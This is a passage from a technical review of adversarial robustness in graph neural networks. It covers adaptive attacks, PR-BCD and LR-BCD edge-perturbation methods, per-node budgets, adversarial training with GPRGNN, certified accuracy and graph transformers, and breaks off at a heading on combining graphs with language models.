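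The attacker's choice of loss also matters. Suppose there are two classes. One node is already misclassified, with a probability of 0.10 for its correct class, and another is correctly classified with 0.55. An edge that pushes the first node to 0.01 raises the cross-entropy by 2.30, while an edge that pushes the second to 0.45 raises it by only 0.20. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first edge, although only the second causes a new error. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore mostly used losses based on the margin between the correct class and its closest rival, including one that levels off once a node is misclassified. Pei and colleagues compared HC-Ref with its competitors using the cross-entropy version of PGD, so a better loss might have done more damage to all of them.

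Mujkanovic and colleagues tested the defences on Cora-ML and Citeseer against evasion and poisoning attacks, both on single nodes and on the whole test set. To test the defences fairly, they retuned them for robustness, and they did the same for the undefended GCN.

They summarised each result as the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. On average, the adaptive attacks cut these areas by 40% compared with attacks designed for an ordinary GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN against attacks on the whole test set, and most of the others performed about the same. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings.

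The low-rank defence fared worst. In the two tests that attacked the whole graph, its accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 24% when 2.5% of edges were changed before training, and to 9% when 5% were changed after training. Random guessing among the seven classes would get about 14%. Developing the attack took about three days, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a quick check for new defences, but they warn against relying on it. If the collection lacked the edits made for the low-rank defence, that defence would partly pass the check. Even an adaptive attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, since a cleverer attack might do more damage.

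Adversarial training was not among the seven defences tested, so the 40% figure does not directly measure its robustness. They gave three reasons for leaving it out. Against poisoning, the defender has only the damaged graph, and adversarial training would make the model robust around that graph, which could reinforce the attack. An adaptive poisoning attack would also have to work through every attack computed during training, which would take a great deal of computation. Finally, they considered it unclear whether adversarial training helps against changed edges, since the gains so far had come from extras such as self-training.

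The first two reasons apply only to poisoning. For evasion, an adversarially trained GCN should be one of the easier defences to attack adaptively, because it is still an ordinary GCN with usable gradients. This makes it surprising that Tao and colleagues tested FLAG without giving the attacker access to the defended model's gradients. Gosch and colleagues did attack the defended models directly in their inductive experiments.

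Using an adaptive attack doesn't fix the flaw in a transductive test, though. GPRGNN would withstand even an attacker who knew all its weights, because in this state its predictions hardly depend on the edges.

### The 2026 benchmark

In the largest re-evaluation to date, Ngo and colleagues take a different view of the attacker. They ran 453,461 experiments with seven attacks, four ordinary models and nine defences on six graphs. Of those runs, 354,501 were used to choose the models' settings. The tests are transductive, with 10% of nodes for training, 10% for choosing settings and 80% for testing.

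They exclude attacks designed to get round a particular defence because they aimed to model a practical situation in which neither side knows what the other is using. That is reasonable to measure, and Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that real attackers are unlikely to know everything about a model. But it shows only how much damage an uninformed attacker does, and the damage can change once an attacker studies the defence.

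Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly on defended models and found only marginal differences from the version that used a surrogate. This doesn't show that adaptive attacks add little, because running a standard attack on a defended model is only the first step of the recipe above, and it can fail for lack of usable gradients.

Their own results hint that the standard attacks were poorly suited to defended models. Their experiments included a simple baseline attack that picks edges using node degrees and features, without gradients or a surrogate model. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, this baseline was on average the weakest of the seven attacks against undefended models, but against defended models it was the strongest in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. The more sophisticated attacks lose their advantage when the target no longer resembles the model they were computed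 on.

Many studies follow NETTACK in choosing 40 target nodes: the ten that the model classifies with the most confidence, the ten with the least, and 20 at random. This selection tends to miss well-connected nodes. Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets, including the ten nodes with the most edges and the ten with the fewest. In their poisoning tests, even undefended models misclassified only 5% to 28% of the best-connected nodes, while poorly connected nodes were far more vulnerable.

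Part of this contrast comes from the budget, which was one to five edges for every target. In a plain average over a node, its neighbours and one false neighbour, the false neighbour has a weight of a quarter if the node originally had two edges and about a fiftieth if it had 50. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead scaled the budget with the node's degree, and found that the number of changes needed to fool a node was usually proportional to its degree. Both budget rules are defensible, but a robust accuracy for single-node attacks means little without the rule and the mix of targets.

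**Choice of settings.** Many studies attack a model with fixed, untuned settings. When Ngo and colleagues chose settings by validation accuracy, as a practitioner would, the models on Cora and Citeseer generally became more vulnerable. For one poisoning attack on GIN, the misclassification rate differed by about 15% on average. On Pubmed, tuning sometimes made the model more robust. The 15% difference is larger than most of the gains reported for adversarial training on changed edges. The choice of settings is a particular concern in the 2019 comparison, where the adversarially trained GCN ran for 1,000 rounds and the ordinary one for 200.

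GNNGuard was the best defence on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Evasion attacks that changed one edge flipped only 5% of its targets on average. It was also one of the seven defences that lost much of their reported robustness under adaptive attacks.

On Chameleon, no attack flipped any of GNNGuard's predictions at any budget, because GNNGuard had deleted every edge in the graph. GPRGNN's perfect score also came from ignoring the graph. The benchmark draws its targets from nodes that the model already classifies correctly, so the score does not reflect the accuracy a model loses by ignoring the graph.

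Ngo and colleagues excluded adversarially trained models from the benchmark because adversarial training needs the clean graph, which is usually unavailable under poisoning. But they also ran every attack as an evasion attack, where the clean graph is available for training. As a result, the two broadest re-evaluations of graph defences both omit adversarial training, and the stricter evidence about it comes mostly from Gosch and colleagues, who were proposing an improved version of it.

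### Average instead of worst-case robustness

All of these tests look for the worst perturbation an attacker can find. An alternative is expected robustness, which replaces the maximum over the perturbation set with an average. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) links a graph network's expected robustness to how close its weight matrices are to orthonormal. An orthonormal matrix does not lengthen any vector, so a small change in the features cannot grow as it passes through the weights. (LAT-GCN's penalty on the output weights has a somewhat similar effect.) The resulting method, GCORN, is designed to resist feature attacks by keeping a GCN's weight matrices close to orthonormal during training.

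The 2026 benchmark tested nine defences, including GCORN, against attacks on edges. With one edge changed on Cora, evasion attacks flipped GCORN's predictions for 22.3% of targets on average, compared with 26.7% for the ordinary GCN. GCORN therefore gave some protection against a kind of attack it was not designed for, but the attackers did not know about the defence.

An average is easier to estimate than a maximum because it needs only samples, not a search. It suits accidental damage, such as citations missing from a database, but can be badly misleading when there is an attacker. Suppose an attacker can make any one of 1,000 edits to a node's surroundings, and only one of them flips the prediction. A random edit leaves the prediction unchanged 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who finds the one harmful edit can still flip it.

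## Limiting edge changes for the whole graph and for each node

The harm a worst-case search can find depends on which edits the attacker may make. Most tests of adversarial training on edges limit only the total number of edge changes across the graph. Gosch and colleagues argue that this allows the attacker too many changes when the task is to classify individual nodes, and that each node also needs its own limit.

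### What a budget for the whole graph allows

They put a 5% budget on Cora-ML at 798 edge changes, while the average degree is 5.68. They seem to have counted every citation twice, once from each end. Zügner and colleagues list 7,981 edges for the same graph, and 5% of those is 399. The argument still holds with 399 changes. Replacing all six citations of a paper takes 12 changes, six deletions and six additions, so an attacker could do this to 33 such papers. Most papers have fewer than three citations, and the attacker could rewire many more of those.

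In their inductive tests, Gosch and colleagues set the budget as a share of the edges around the attacked nodes:

$$\Delta=\Big\lfloor \varepsilon\cdot\tfrac12\sum_{u\in\mathcal A}d_u\Big\rfloor,$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of attacked nodes and $d_u$ is the degree of node $u$. With about 281 test nodes on Cora-ML, a 10% budget comes to roughly 80 changes and a 25% budget to roughly 200. Both are less than one change per node, but nothing makes the attacker spread them evenly, and a false edge does the most damage at a node with few true ones. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a self-trained GCN with budgets of 10% and 25%, most of the nodes that changed class had received more edge changes than they had edges. Researchers who attack single targets rarely go far beyond the target's degree.

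*Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026), a defence paper, still limits only the share of edges changed across the whole graph. NETTACK's rule about the distribution of node degrees does not solve the problem either. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) that an attacker could rewire the whole graph without changing the degree distribution, by repeatedly swapping the endpoints of random pairs of edges.

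### When an edge change alters the true label

An adversarial example should keep its true label, but people can't check this by eye on a large graph. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* therefore used synthetic graphs, for which the best possible prediction can be computed from the rules that generated the graphs.

Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. An edge joins two nodes of the same class with probability 0.63% and two nodes of different classes with probability 0.15%, to match Cora. Each node has 21 features drawn from a normal distribution around its class's mean. The number $K$ is the distance between the two class means in standard deviations, so a higher $K$ makes the features more informative. The reference is the Bayes classifier, which picks the more likely class given all the features, edges and known labels. If an edge change alters the Bayes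 classifier's choice for a node, the study counts that node's true label as changed.

A little arithmetic shows how easily this happens. An edge to a node of some class makes that class 0.63/0.15 = 4.2 times as likely, so what matters is roughly the lead of same-class edges over other-class edges. A node with three same-class edges and one other-class edge has a lead of 2. Two false edges produce a tie, and a third reverses the verdict. More generally, take a node with $s$ same-class edges and $d$ other-class edges, and add as many false edges as its degree. The lead becomes

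$$s-d-(s+d)=-2d,$$

which is negative if the node had even one other-class edge to begin with. With two more changes, the lead is negative for every node. Features can outweigh this. On average they are worth about a third of an edge at $K=1$ and about three edges at $K=3$.

The next table shows the percentage of new nodes whose most likely class changed when the study linked them to nodes of the other class. The first row gives the accuracy of the best classifier that uses features alone.

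| | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from features alone | 59.0 | 68.4 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| 1 change | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 changes | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 changes | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| As many as the degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Degree plus 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The last row is NETTACK's usual budget. Where the edges matter for the prediction, that budget can alter the label of most nodes.

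A model that keeps its old prediction after such a change counts as robust in an ordinary test, even though the Bayes classifier now disagrees with it. The study calls this over-robustness. At $K=0.5$, with a budget equal to the degree, over-robustness accounted for 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness when the attack chose new neighbours with similar features, and for 11.4% under NETTACK. Correcting for it did not change the ranking of the models when the attack was strong, but could when the attack was weak.

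Adversarial training makes the problem worse because it keeps the original label on the altered graph. If the altered edges clearly indicate the other class, the model can lower its loss by ignoring edges, and some models learn to do this.

Changing a node's edges does not always change its true label. A false citation does not change what a paper is about. In the synthetic graphs, a node receives its class before its edges, and later edits leave that class as it was. The edits do change which class is most likely for someone who trusts the graph. Whether a model should follow that change depends on the application. If a criminal takes over a social media account and links it to other criminals, the account's correct label has changed. For a paper with false citations, a defence should keep the old prediction, but it may have to give edges very little weight to do so.

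### PR-BCD: searching a random block of pairs

The attack in these tests, PR-BCD, comes from Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*. The name stands for projected randomized block coordinate descent. The attack works like the PGD topology attack, but keeps variables for only a random block of node pairs at a time:

1. Draw a block of random node pairs and give each a flip value of 0.
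2. Take one gradient step on these values to raise the loss, and project them back into the budget as PGD does.
3. Keep the pairs with values above 0 and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half of the values are above 0, drop the lowest ones until half of the block is free.
4. Return to step 2. In the final rounds, stop replacing pairs and reduce the step size.
5. Sample real graphs from the final values, again as in PGD, and return the most harmful one that fits the budget.

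For testing, Gosch and colleagues ran 400 rounds with replacement and 100 without. For each attack during training, they ran only 20 rounds.

Geisler and colleagues used a block of 500,000 node pairs on the smaller graphs. Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs, so in 400 rounds each pair comes up about 25 times or more on average. On ogbn-arxiv, they used a block of 3 million, but the graph has about 14 billion pairs, so 400 rounds could cover at most about 8% of them. They argue that an effective attack does not have to test every edge. On Cora-ML, where both attacks can run, changing 10% of edges lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5% with PR-BCD and to 66.2% with PGD. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) later adapted PR-BCD to poisoning.

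PR-BCD still falls short of the worst case. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with an evolutionary search. It starts with many random sets of edge changes, keeps those that lower accuracy most, combines them and mutates the results at random. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best previous attack. Enlarging PR-BCD's block to as many as 4 million pairs did not noticeably improve the attack, so its main weakness is probably the gradient search, which can get stuck, rather than the pairs it misses. Robust accuracies measured with PR-BCD are therefore probably too high.

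### LR-BCD: adding a limit for each node

LR-BCD, short for locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent, is the version of the attack that Gosch and colleagues built to enforce both kinds of limit. It differs from PR-BCD mainly in the projection. Finding the nearest point that satisfies a separate limit for every node is notoriously hard, so LR-BCD solves an easier problem approximately:

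$$\max_{C}\ \sum_{i,j}S_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\le\Delta,\qquad \sum_jP_{ij}\le\Delta_i\ \text{ for every node } i.$$

$S_{ij}$ is the score of a pair after the gradient step, $C_{ij}$ is the share of it to keep (from 0 to 1), and $P_{ij}$ is that share of the score after clipping to the range from 0 to 1. The total budget is $\Delta$, and node $i$ has a limit of $\Delta_i$.

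This is a knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a limited capacity. Each pair of nodes is an item that counts toward three limits, one for the whole graph and one for each of its two nodes. LR-BCD chooses pairs greedily, going from the highest score to the lowest and accepting each pair that still fits within all three limits.

Suppose four pairs have the scores below, the total budget is 2, and each node allows one change.

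| Pair | Score | After PR-BCD's projection | After LR-BCD's projection | LR-BCD's final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Flip |
| a–c | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | Leave |
| a–d | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | Leave |
| c–d | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Flip |

The scores add up to 2.8, so PR-BCD subtracts 0.2 from each. Node a then has 1.8 expected changes, nearly the whole budget. LR-BCD accepts a–b first, which leaves node a with room for only 0.1, so it skips a–c and a–d and accepts c–d. The final step counts each flip as a full change and, using the same order, also selects a–b and c–d. Without the node limits, it would select the two changes with the highest scores, a–b and a–c, which both involve node a.

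Greedy packing can miss the best set of edges. If the only candidates were a–b with 0.9, a–c with 0.8 and b–d with 0.8, the final step would choose a–b. The node limits would then rule out the other two, although a–c and b–d together total 1.6. Gosch and colleagues tested the greedy method by removing the node limits, and found that LR-BCD then did about as much damage as PR-BCD on Cora-ML. But this mistake happens only with node limits, so the test could not detect it.

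Node limits were already common in work that proves predictions safe. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) uses them to shorten the search for a harmful change. For example, if an attacker can delete at most two of five edges at a node, the search can treat the other three as fixed once it has deleted two.

### Whether half the degree is too strict

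Gosch and colleagues set each node's limit to half its degree, rounded down. The attacker can change no edges at a node of degree 1, one at a node of degree 2 or 3, and two at a node of degree 4. On ogbn-arxiv they used a quarter of the degree, so a node needs at least four edges before the attacker can change any. A new edge counts toward the limits of both nodes it connects, so the attacker can't link a well-connected paper to a paper with a single citation. The predicted class of the paper with a single citation can still change, because a two-layer GCN's prediction also depends on its neighbour's edges.

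The attacker remains strong even under these rules. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of an ordinary GCN on new nodes.

| Graph | Clean | PR-BCD, 10% | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 25% | LR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.9 | 59.1 | 60.8 | 44.1 | 47.9 |
| Cora-ML | 82.5 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 38.0 | 48.5 |
| Citeseer | 72.0 | 51.7 | 54.7 | 38.0 | 45.3 |
| Pubmed | 77.4 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 39.3 | 52.8 |

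With 25% of edges changed, LR-BCD does 65% to 89% as much damage as PR-BCD. The difference is smaller at 10%, since a small total budget leaves fewer edge changes to concentrate on a few nodes.

With 25% of edges changed on Cora-ML, an ordinary GAT kept 33.1% accuracy under PR-BCD but only 27.1% under LR-BCD. LR-BCD also lowered accuracy more on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. PR-BCD may produce any graph that LR-BCD may, so LR-BCD could never do more damage if both searches were perfect. PR-BCD must therefore have missed much better attacks on this model.

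Geisler and colleagues' attacks on single nodes also suggest that a budget of half a node's degree is enough to do harm. On Cora-ML, PR-BCD changed a GCN's prediction for 38% of targets with a budget of a quarter of the degree, 65% with half, and 96% with the full degree. On ogbn-arxiv, a quarter was enough to change the prediction for 92% of targets, so the lower limit there seems reasonable. These figures leave out nodes whose budget would round down to zero, the same nodes that LR-BCD protects completely.

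The limit might even be too loose, if the aim is to preserve the true label. In the two-class synthetic model, ignoring features and rounding, adding half the degree in false edges preserves the label if

$$s-d>\tfrac12(s+d),\quad\text{or}\quad s>3d.$$

In other words, fewer than a quarter of the node's original edges may lead to the other class. On Cora, 19% of edges join papers of different classes, so a typical paper narrowly meets this condition, but many would not. This is only a rough guide because Cora has seven classes and informative features. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear method for finding the best limit and leave the choice to experts in each application.

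### What real attackers could do

Both budgets limit how many edges change, but a real attacker's main constraint is often which edges they can reach. *IGA-LWP* (2026), which attacks predictions of link weights, likens an attacker with access to the whole graph to a data publisher who wants to hide sensitive relationships before releasing a dataset. Its more limited attacker resembles a recommender system user, who can change only their own account's links. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) notes that attackers on social networks often control just a few bot accounts.

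A limit of half the degree fits such attackers badly. A bot can follow thousands of accounts in a day, far more than half its degree, and a new account has a limit of zero. LR-BCD can also delete a friendship between two other users if both have enough edges, which a bot can't do. Similarly, an author can put any number of references in a new paper but can't remove a citation from someone else's. Zügner and colleagues' original threat model fits these cases better because it can require every change to touch one of a chosen set of attacker nodes. A training attack could combine that rule with tight limits at all the other nodes.

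*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) studies groups that inject new nodes to hide several fraudsters at once. It bases the number of injected nodes on how many distinct neighbours the fraudsters have, because a budget based on the sum of their degrees can be too large. For example, if three fraudsters all review the same ten products, their degrees add up to 30, although they have only ten neighbours between them.

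## Which models benefit from adversarial training

Adversarial training can only adjust what a model's weights control. A GCN's weights control how it processes features, but the normalised adjacency matrix alone determines how much each node draws on its neighbours. Gosch and colleagues thought this limitation helped to explain the weak results of earlier adversarial training, so they tried models that learn how much to rely on the edges.

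### Graph diffusion with fixed and learned weights

Graph diffusion spreads information along the edges as a weighted sum of powers of the normalised adjacency matrix:

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\hat A^kH\Big),\qquad H=\mathrm{MLP}(X).$$

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) computes class scores $H$ from each node's own features. Multiplying by $\hat A^k$ spreads those scores over $k$ steps, and $\gamma_k$ weights the result. If only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero, the model ignores the edges.

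A GCN layer uses only the first power of the normalized adjacency matrix. APPNP sums several powers with fixed weights. In the version Gosch and colleagues trained, the weights are 0.1 for $k=0$, 0.09 for $k=1$, 0.081 for $k=2$ and so on, with the remaining 0.349 on the tenth power. GPRGNN has the same structure but learns its eleven weights along with the MLP, and they can be negative. ChebNetII learns a similar sum but builds it from Chebyshev polynomials of the matrix without self-loops, which limits the large oscillations that high powers can produce.

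The three-node graph a–b–c, with features 1, 0 and −2, shows how learned weights can keep an attack from changing a prediction. If the scores $H$ are the features themselves, node a's value is 1 after zero steps, 0.5 after one and 0.083 after two. If an attacker adds the edge a–c, the values become 1, −0.333 and −0.333. A model that uses only the two-step value then changes its prediction for node a, because the sign flips. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on the three values, the score falls from 0.646 to 0.333 and the prediction stays the same. But putting all the weight on $k=0$ would give node b, whose feature is 0, a score of 0 and therefore no prediction.

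A GAT's flexibility comes instead from edge weights that depend on the node features, so it could learn to discount a false edge between dissimilar nodes.

### The inductive experiments

Gosch and colleagues tested these models in their inductive set-up, in which test nodes join the graph after training. On the smaller citation graphs, they labelled 20 nodes per class for training and 20 for validation and left the other training nodes unlabelled. The training attack could change 20% of the edges. Training used the clean graph for the first ten epochs and stopped once the loss on attacked validation nodes had not improved for 200 epochs.

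The test attacks were PR-BCD, which limits only the total number of changes, and LR-BCD, which also limits changes at each node. Both were adaptive, since they used the gradients of the model under test. The results are averages over three random splits.

On Citeseer, with 25% of edges attacked under per-node limits, an ordinary GCN reached 45.3% accuracy. Compared with this baseline, adversarial training added 10.9 points, switching to GPRGNN without it added 5.5, and doing both added 24.8, for an accuracy of 70.1%. The median-based defence Soft-Median-GDC added 16.2 points.

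However, the adversarially trained models also used self-training, while the ordinary models and SoftMedian did not. The appendix to the same paper includes models with self-training alone, so the two effects can be separated. The table gives accuracy in per cent under the same attack.

| Model | Ordinary | Self-training | Self-training and adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45.3 | 54.5 | 56.2 |
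| APPNP | 48.3 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| GAT | 29.4 | 38.6 | 53.7 |
| ChebNetII | 55.7 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| GPRGNN | 50.8 | 63.7 | 70.1 |
| SoftMedian | 61.5 | – | – |

Self-training accounts for 9.2 points of the GCN's 10.9-point gain. Of GPRGNN's 24.8-point gain, 5.5 points come from the architecture, 12.9 from self-training and 6.4 from adversarial training. GPRGNN with self-training alone beats SoftMedian, but SoftMedian might also improve with self-training. GRAND is a fairer comparison because it also learns from unlabelled nodes. In a separate comparison under the same attack, GRAND reached 59.7% and adversarially trained GPRGNN reached 64.6%.

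Even so, the attack lowered the final model's accuracy by only 3.6 points, from a clean accuracy of 73.7%, compared with a drop of 26.7 points for the ordinary GCN.

The next table shows how many points adversarial training added to self-training on four graphs, again with 25% of edges attacked under node limits.

| Graph | GCN | APPNP | ChebNetII | GPRGNN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 15.1 |
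| Cora | 1.0 | 1.3 | −1.7 | 2.4 | 15.3 |
| Cora-ML | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 8.9 | 27.7 |
| Pubmed | 2.8 | 3.9 | – | 12.9 | 12.2 |

The GCN and APPNP, which cannot adjust their reliance on edges, gained less than 4 points everywhere. GPRGNN and the GAT mostly gained more. With three splits, the smaller differences could easily be noise, but the pattern supports the argument that flexible models benefit more. ChebNetII fits this pattern less well, since it gained less than GPRGNN even though it can represent much the same filters. On Cora, its average clean accuracy was 6.7 points below the ordinary GCN's, with a standard error of 9.6, which suggests that its training was unstable.

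The GAT gained so much partly because it started so low. When the attack was limited at each node, the GAT ended up no better than an adversarially trained GCN. Without those limits, a GAT trained against PR-BCD beat a GCN trained the same way by 4 to 16 points, but some of that lead is probably because PR-BCD is weak against GATs. On Citeseer, PR-BCD lowered this GAT's accuracy only to 59.8%, while LR-BCD lowered it to 55.6% despite being more restricted.

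### Results on other graphs

On Cora-ML, GPRGNN's results closely match those on Citeseer. With 25% of edges attacked under node limits, the ordinary GCN reached 48.5% accuracy and the ordinary GPRGNN 57.0%. Self-training raised GPRGNN's accuracy to 65.5%, and adding adversarial training raised it to 74.4%. GPRGNN's clean accuracy stayed between 83% and 85%.

Squirrel is a harder case because most of its edges join nodes of different classes. Under the same attack, accuracy was 15.8% for the ordinary GCN, 28.4% for the ordinary GPRGNN and 33.8% for the adversarially trained GPRGNN. The last two figures have standard errors of 5.1 and 3.7 points, so adversarial training may not have helped. Clean accuracy fell across the same three models, from 42.0% to 40.0% to 37.8%.

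On ogbn-arxiv, where self-training plays no part, Gosch and colleagues trained with a budget of 5%. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Training | Clean | LR-BCD, 5% | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | Ordinary | 70.6 | 52.4 | 48.4 | 46.9 |
| | Against LR-BCD | 68.2 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 50.4 |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 71.9 | 54.6 | 52.3 | 50.3 |
| | Against LR-BCD | 70.9 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 48.4 |

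Here APPNP, which has fixed weights, gained more than GPRGNN. GPRGNN gained about 1 point under LR-BCD and lost 2 points under PR-BCD. Training GPRGNN against PR-BCD gave even worse results, with an accuracy of 44.4% under PR-BCD at the 10% budget.

Gosch and colleagues attribute the reversal to the structure of this graph, where changing even 1% or 2% of edges does a lot of damage. The graph has about 91,000 training labels, compared with 20 per class on the small graphs, so GPRGNN's advantage may also depend on scarce labels and self-training. A larger training budget may also help. When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN with a budget of 10%, an attacker needed about twice as many edge changes to push its accuracy below that of a network that doesn't use edges.

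### What the filters learned

GPRGNN has only eleven diffusion weights, so the effect of adversarial training on them is easy to see. Without node limits, the large weights were $\gamma_0$, $\gamma_2$ and, to a lesser extent, $\gamma_4$, while the weights on odd powers were close to zero. Gosch and colleagues interpret this as the model falling back on each node's own features, because two steps can lead to a neighbour and back. With node limits, the model kept using information from neighbouring nodes.

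Gosch and colleagues also plotted the learned diffusion for Karate Club, a small friendship network. Trained without node limits, GPRGNN made almost no use of the friendships. They comment that such a model is certainly robust to changed edges but "not a very useful GNN".

The eigenvalues give another view of the same weights. Diffusion multiplies each eigenvector's pattern by

$$g(\lambda)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\lambda^k.$$

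A two-layer GCN without the ReLU multiplies the pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $\lambda^2$. In the three-node graph, this keeps the pattern with eigenvalue 1, in which all nodes have the same sign, and shrinks the other two to 25% and 3%. A filter that favours what neighbours have in common, as this one does, is called low-pass. GPRGNN was also low-pass after ordinary training. Adversarial training without node limits made it high-pass on Citeseer, Cora and Cora-ML, so it emphasised differences between neighbours. With node limits, it stayed broadly low-pass but used more of the spectrum.

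On the citation graphs, the models still depend on edges, so "almost ignores the graph" is too strong a description. A model that ignored edges would have a flat filter, neither low-pass nor high-pass. Even powers of $\hat A$ also carry plenty of information from other nodes. In the three-node graph, $\hat A^2$ gives node a weights of 0.417 on itself, 0.340 on b and 0.167 on c. The models trained without node limits remained vulnerable to edge changes. On Cora, changing 25% of edges with PR-BCD lowered GPRGNN's accuracy from 79.9% to 66.3%.

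### Certified accuracy

Every attack can miss a better one, so Gosch and colleagues also computed certificates. They used sparse smoothing, a form of randomised smoothing for graphs, which replaces one prediction with a vote:

1. Make 100,000 noisy copies of the graph. Delete each existing edge with probability 0.6 and add each missing edge with probability 0.01.
2. Run the model on every copy, and count each prediction for a node as one vote.
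3. Take the class with the most votes as the prediction.
4. Calculate the most that an attacker's changes could shift the vote. If the winner would still win, the prediction is certified.

Suppose an attacker deletes an edge that appears in 40% of the noisy copies. Afterwards, the noise puts it back in 1% of them. If the winning class has 70% of the votes before the deletion, the worst case for the defender is that this class wins every copy with the edge and half of the copies without it. After the deletion, the class still gets 1% + 49.5% = 50.5% of the votes, so the prediction doesn't change.

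The same calculation gives a threshold of about 83% for one added edge. The thresholds rise to 96% for five deletions and 99% for three additions.

Certified accuracy is the share of nodes whose prediction is correct and certified. The guarantee applies to the vote rather than to a single run of the model, and it has a small chance of error because it relies on sampling. The table gives results for Citeseer in per cent.

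| Model | Training | Vote on the clean graph | Up to 5 deletions | Up to 3 additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 38.3 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| | Against LR-BCD | 35.3 | 17.9 | 12.4 |
| SoftMedian | Ordinary | 63.5 | 62.3 | 62.0 |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 56.2 | 46.1 | 44.1 |
| | Against LR-BCD | 72.3 | 69.8 | 69.1 |
| | Against PR-BCD | 71.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 |

Adversarially trained GPRGNN had by far the highest certified accuracy and was the best model on Cora and Cora-ML. The adversarially trained models also used self-training, and the certified results do not include models that used self-training alone.

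Models that make little use of edges also do better under this noise. In a graph of 2,000 nodes, adding 1% of the missing edges gives each node about 20 false neighbours, while most of its true edges disappear. An ordinary GCN's accuracy falls from 72.0% to 38.3% under this noise before any attack. A model that ignored edges would lose no accuracy, and all its correct predictions would be certified against any number of edge changes. High certified accuracy therefore can't show whether a model has learned to handle false edges or has stopped using edges.

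### Whether ignoring edges counts as a defence

If an attacker can rewire whole neighbourhoods, edges are unreliable evidence, and a model that ignores them may be the best solution to the min-max problem. Training that produces such a model has worked in that sense, but an ordinary MLP also ignores edges and is immune to every edge attack without adversarial training. A graph defence is therefore worth having only if it outperforms an MLP.

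Gosch and colleagues compared GPRGNN with an MLP on ogbn-arxiv but left the MLP out of their tables for the smaller graphs. A fair comparison on those graphs would require training the MLP on the same predicted labels as GPRGNN. A GNN produced those labels using the edges, so an MLP trained on them could learn from the edges indirectly and might do much better than one trained on 20 labels per class.

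Whether an adversarially trained graph model is a better choice than such an MLP depends partly on how often attacks happen. On Citeseer, adversarially trained GPRGNN scored 73.7% on the clean graph and 70.1% under the 25% attack with node limits. If the MLP scored 71%, GPRGNN would have the higher average accuracy unless attacks of that strength occurred more than 75% of the time. If the MLP scored 68%, GPRGNN would be better even under constant attack. The results on the small graphs show that GPRGNN is a much better defence than a GCN, but without the MLP's actual score they don't show that a defender needs a graph model at all.

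### Graph transformers

In a graph transformer, every node can typically attend to every other node, whether or not an edge joins them. The model receives the edges as extra information. Graphormer, for example, learns a vector for each possible node degree. It also learns a number for each possible path length between two nodes, and this number raises or lowers the attention between them.

These quantities are defined only for whole degrees and path lengths, so a gradient attack cannot use fractional edges. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* solves this by interpolating. A node with a degree of 2.3 gets 70% of the vector for degree 2 and 30% of the vector for degree 3. An edge of weight 0.25 counts as four steps long, so a low-weight edge does not create a shortcut. When all edge weights are 0 or 1, the output is the same as the original model's.

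In the paper's tests, Graphormer had to detect fake news from retweet trees, where each node is a user and each edge a retweet. The attacker could attach real users from other trees but not alter their features. With a budget of 10%, the attack lowered accuracy from 98% to 38% on celebrity news and from 92% to 67% on political news.

The defence was a version of "free" adversarial training that samples a graph with no fractional edges before each weight update. On both datasets, the GCN gained little robustness, while Graphormer gained a lot and ended up much more robust than the adversarially trained GCN. The paper presents these results only as plots. It suggests that Graphormer benefits more because it can learn which nodes to attend to, much as GPRGNN can learn which powers to use.

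This fits the large gains of the GAT, which also uses attention, but the experiment does not isolate attention as the cause, because Graphormer also had more layers than the GCN (six or eight, compared with two or three) and received information about degrees and distances. Each test used only 50 graphs, and the political dataset had about 63 for training. An adversarially trained GAT would have been a useful comparison.

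### Models that combine graphs with language models

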